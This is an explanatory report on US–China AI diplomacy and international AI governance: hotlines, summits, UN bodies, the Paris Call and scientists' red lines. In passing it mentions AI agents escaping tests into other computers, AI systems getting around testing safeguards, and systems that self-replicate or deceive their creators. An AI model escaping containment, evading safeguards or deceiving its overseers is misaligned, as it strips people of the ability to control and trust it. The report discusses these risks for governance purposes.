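The hotline would be useful if, say, one country's defensive AI reacted automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the reaction for an attack. The first government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it.

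During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an existing military hotline, but the Chinese side did not answer. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, argues that Chinese officials will not speak to Americans until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An automated cyberattack could do its damage much faster. A second hotline would have the same weakness unless Beijing allowed the officials on duty to share basic facts without waiting for a political decision.

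Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Their agreements cover some of the same ground, but less precisely. Finance officials set up the September channel for reporting incidents, but nobody has said whether the armed forces will use it. The governments also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communication. Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes human involvement in military decisions, but not the definition Jiang asked for or any rule about cyberattacks.

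### Which steps could survive a crisis?

Lonergan thinks the September measures should be judged as confidence-building rather than arms control, because they have no means of enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power. By that standard, vague promises matter less than whether officials use the channel.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, proposes building on the Lima statement. Britain, France and Russia could join it, and the United States and China could add detailed rules for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to agree on which uses are unacceptable. The Center for American Progress had proposed an "AI red phone", a working group on how each side tests and restricts its models, and a joint declaration that research on controlling AI is a public good and that both countries should publish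 it.

Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5, once for how much the talks could achieve and once for how much the topic mattered. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

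Kimmel found this small group largely through his own contacts, and the former negotiators may be pessimistic because their own talks went badly. Their pessimism still deserves some weight because they know how Chinese delegations behave under pressure. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the top subjects were nuclear risk, misuse by non-state actors, controls on what models reveal about biology, and AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

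The US Energy Department has experience with part of this list. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have used a top-secret system to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Officials could not share those tests with China, but they could discuss how to organise testing and what to do when a model fails.

Kimmel also warns against promises that nobody can check. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' advantage. The promise depended on what a government knew and intended, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. An agreement to keep AI from "misuse" would have the same flaw. It would be easier to judge a promise to report within a set time when an AI agent escapes from a test and enters other computers, because the country that owns those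 computers could often find the evidence itself.

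## Can other countries set standards if the two powers do not agree?

Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, but an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory could still harm their citizens. Since 2023 they have tried to influence the rules through summits, UN bodies, a treaty and joint declarations. Writing a standard is easier than getting the companies that build the most capable models to follow it, because nearly all of those companies are under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

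| Forum | Members | Powers | Main output | Absent powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit series, from 2023 | Governments and companies the host invites | None | Voluntary declarations and company commitments | China did not sign at Seoul in 2024, nor the US at Paris in 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries, including the US, and the EU at its launch | None over companies | Joint tests of AI systems | China |
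| UN scientific panel, 2025 | 40 experts | Assesses evidence, cannot prescribe policy | Yearly report | The US voted against appointing its members |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Discussion only | Yearly meeting | None by rule, but the US rejects global governance of AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed 2025 | States that accept China's invitation | For its members to decide | China's proposal | The US is unlikely to join |
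| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the US, UK, EU and Japan | Binds states that ratify it | A treaty on human rights, democracy and law | China |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments, plus companies | None | Promises on testing, shutdown and incident alerts | The US and China |

### Summits and joint testing

The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They agreed that many AI risks are international and need international cooperation, but they did not agree on what to do about them.

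The summits that followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each had a different set of signatories. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration backed by 61 countries and blocs, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The two texts they both accepted, from Bletchley and New Delhi, are among the least demanding.

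The Seoul summit had the most practical result. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several leading developers published safety frameworks, but nobody could enforce the promises, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to pause.

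The national AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024. Their joint tests of models and AI agents show how much a result depends on the language of the test or the laboratory running it. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Yaqi Li's China Focus prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, treats the loss of the word "safety" as part of Washington's turn from shared risks to competition.

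That account of the motive is probably right, but rivals may find measurement easier to discuss than safety. The network's name matters less than China's absence from it. The network can make American, British and Japanese tests comparable, but its members cannot learn from it whether Chinese laboratories test their models the same way.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue in August 2025. No more than two of the panel's 40 members may have the same nationality. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

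The United States has opposed this work from the start. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

China Focus calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles from two years earlier. That is convincing for the United States, but China's position has changed much less, since it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023.

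Guterres went further at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

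The UN chief argues for a common framework because he thinks separate efforts will fail. In September he warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). That same month, Donald Trump had AI executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

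Governments can agree on a political declaration within a year, but probably not on a treaty with inspectors, as the slow talks on the Biological Weapons Convention suggest. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, and the United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council. Secretary-General Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for an agreement.

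### China's organisation and a plan from Beijing

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a Pacific summit that autumn. The proposal appeals to developing countries that want technology and training as well as rules. But three days before China announced the proposal, the Trump administration had told agencies in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The US government would therefore have trouble accepting a standard from the organization even if American engineers approved of it.

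*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the UN at the centre instead. Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project for the World Internet Conference, which is also based in Beijing. Contributors and programme members came from Britain, Germany, Brazil, Russia and elsewhere, as well as from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state bodies, but everyone in the writing group worked at a Chinese institution or for the conference. The report is best read as a largely Chinese proposal that foreign experts helped with, rather than a joint position.

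The plan has four main parts:

- **A platform.** The General Assembly would authorise a body to coordinate the UN's scattered AI work, set standards and have some power of oversight. International conventions could gradually add duties for states.
- **Talks matched to the risk.** Experts would handle routine risks, specialised organisations would handle those in their own sectors, and national leaders would discuss the most serious.
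- **Emergency measures.** Countries could act together to suspend dangerous research, stop a model's deployment or restrict the money behind it.
- **Unequal duties.** Countries with advanced AI would carry more of the burden, and poorer ones would get technology, finance and training.

Zeng and colleagues borrow from climate science, aviation, the peer reviews of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the emergency system of the International Health Regulations. These are sensible models for a forum that includes rivals, since none requires one great power to inspect another's secret sites. The plan's own emergency measures are much more ambitious. Suspending research in an American or Chinese laboratory would need its government's consent, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain how to get it.

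The plan also fails to keep safety separate from rivalry. It criticises export controls, "technological blockades" and rule-making by small cliques, and calls for international rules for computing power and chips. An American official would see this as an attempt to loosen the chip controls through the UN, while a Kenyan official might see a fair request, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Like the nuclear treaty of 1968, the plan links safety to an offer of technology for countries that have little of it, and this link is much of its appeal outside the two powers.

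### A binding treaty with a gap

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed. The United States signed under Joe Biden. The treaty takes effect three months after five countries, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

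Governments that ratify the treaty must assess the risks of the AI systems it covers and give people a way to challenge decisions made with AI. It applies mainly to public authorities and companies acting for them, and would help someone wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm. But it excludes national security, so it would do little about a dangerous model in a military laboratory. A treaty on democracy and the rule of law was also never likely to attract China. Its drafters could make it legally binding because they chose a subject on which the members already largely agreed.

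### From mandatory testing to the Paris Call

Finland and Norway made a firmer appeal in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also wanted countries to share incident reports and suggested that the UN might support such a body (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)).

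Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

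The most specific promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a common format, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels. Other commitments are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

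The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

Even so, the Paris Call shows that other governments can deal directly with American companies. Bessent joined the discussion but the US government did not sign, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. This only works with willing companies, though, and Google, Meta and every Chinese developer stayed out. A company that signs voluntarily can also change its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing.

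### Agreements among scientists

Scientists can sometimes agree on things their governments cannot. In 1957 about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, after Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called for such a meeting. Noema credits the Pugwash conferences with helping to bring about the partial test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the superpowers had their own strong reasons for both treaties.

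The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the researchers agreed on red lines for AI development, including that nobody should build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, deceive their creators or help make weapons of mass destruction.

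In Venice later that year, they asked governments for an international body to bring safety authorities together and eventually audit national rules, perhaps with access to markets depending on compliance. They also wanted developers to make a detailed case to their own governments that a system was safe. Finally, they asked for independent funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

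Governments have adopted some of the scientists' ideas. Some require safety assessments, and China's 2025 safety framework covers loss of control. But no international auditor exists, and no government has come near the funding target. Later policies resemble the scientists' ideas, but this does not prove that the ideas influenced them, because many of the same researchers also advise governments and companies.

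The Singapore Consensus is a modest agreement on which AI safety problems need research. The first edition followed a conference hosted by Singapore's government in April 2025 and had 88 signatories from 11 countries. It does not commit a government to spend money or restrict a company, but it is still useful because researchers and funders can act on it without a treaty.

The global call for AI red lines, from September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Over 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, and the journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN. The call suggested examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that replicate themselves, but left the choice to governments. Within days, Kratsios rejected global governance of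 AI. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such list.

China Focus argues that joint research survived the political freeze of 2025 because it did not depend on official money or permission. Foundations paid for much of it, and the researchers knew each other. But this independence also limits its influence. For instance, there is no procedure for passing the definitions in the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary to the American standards agency. Li suggests appointing people to connect these dialogues with standards bodies in both countries, which would cost little and not require a summit. It might also make the dialogues a more tempting target when relations worsen.

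### The case for wide forums

According to UN figures that Zeng and colleagues cite, 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven recent initiatives on governing AI, and only seven countries took part in all of them. The figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count initiatives by groups such as the G7 and G20, which most countries cannot join. But the absent countries are mostly poor, and their people will use the same models as everyone else.

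Guterres therefore argues that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power.

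Fairness is one reason to include these countries, and another is that safety rules will work better if more countries help carry them out. Criminals can run a dangerous open model from almost anywhere, so a government with no testers and nobody to receive an alert is a weak point for everyone. Countries also have less reason to enforce a rule they had no say in.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks Western governments are missing a system that is already taking shape. His team at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The team found that these bodies had similar goals, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, but different methods. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the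 African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov argues that countries can cooperate if they accept different rules that serve the same purpose.

He also thinks this agreement will last because the organisations reached it separately, in response to shared problems. But by his own account, the G20 had endorsed the OECD's AI principles by 2024, so some of the similarity comes from copying, and the organisations may have been less independent than he thinks. The shared priorities are also mostly about ordinary uses of AI, where different rules may achieve the same thing, such as two rules on explaining a loan decision. With a dangerous model, a duty to disclose it does not achieve the same thing as a power to stop it.

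### Force, rivalry and what others can do alone

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports international rules but finds the present forums weak. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he calls the efforts so far mostly "disjointed and reactive". He supports a light global compact limited to extreme risks, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The compact would help settle what the standards cover but not how to enforce them, since he too relies on the self-interest of the two powers.

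The more serious objection is that a wide forum gives rivals another place to compete. China gains influence with other countries by supporting the UN while only Paraguay votes with the United States. The United States gains influence by selling those countries American AI systems and the standards built into them. Governments such as Indonesia's or Kenya's can use this competition to get better terms, as Turbov says ASEAN already does, but each new organisation also gives the two powers more to disagree about.

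Other countries can enforce some standards without agreement from Washington or Beijing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell in Europe. The Act carries penalties, and most companies would be reluctant to give up such a large market. It has much less influence over models that companies keep for their own research, and it exempts military uses.

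A few smaller countries also control parts of the chip supply. The Netherlands and Japan both have companies that advanced chipmaking depends on. Both countries signed the Paris Call, but the declaration does not mention chips. If they withheld equipment to enforce a safety rule, they would become part of the rivalry they were trying to stay out of.

Countries without frontier AI can set rules for what companies sell or run on their territory and expect the two powers to tolerate them, but they have much less chance of deciding what those powers build at home. Nuclear treaties show a similar difference. In 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Latin American states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region, and by 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had formally promised to respect the ban. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons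 everywhere, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The regional ban required the nuclear powers to keep their weapons out of a place where most of them had none, while the global ban would require them to give up their arsenals.
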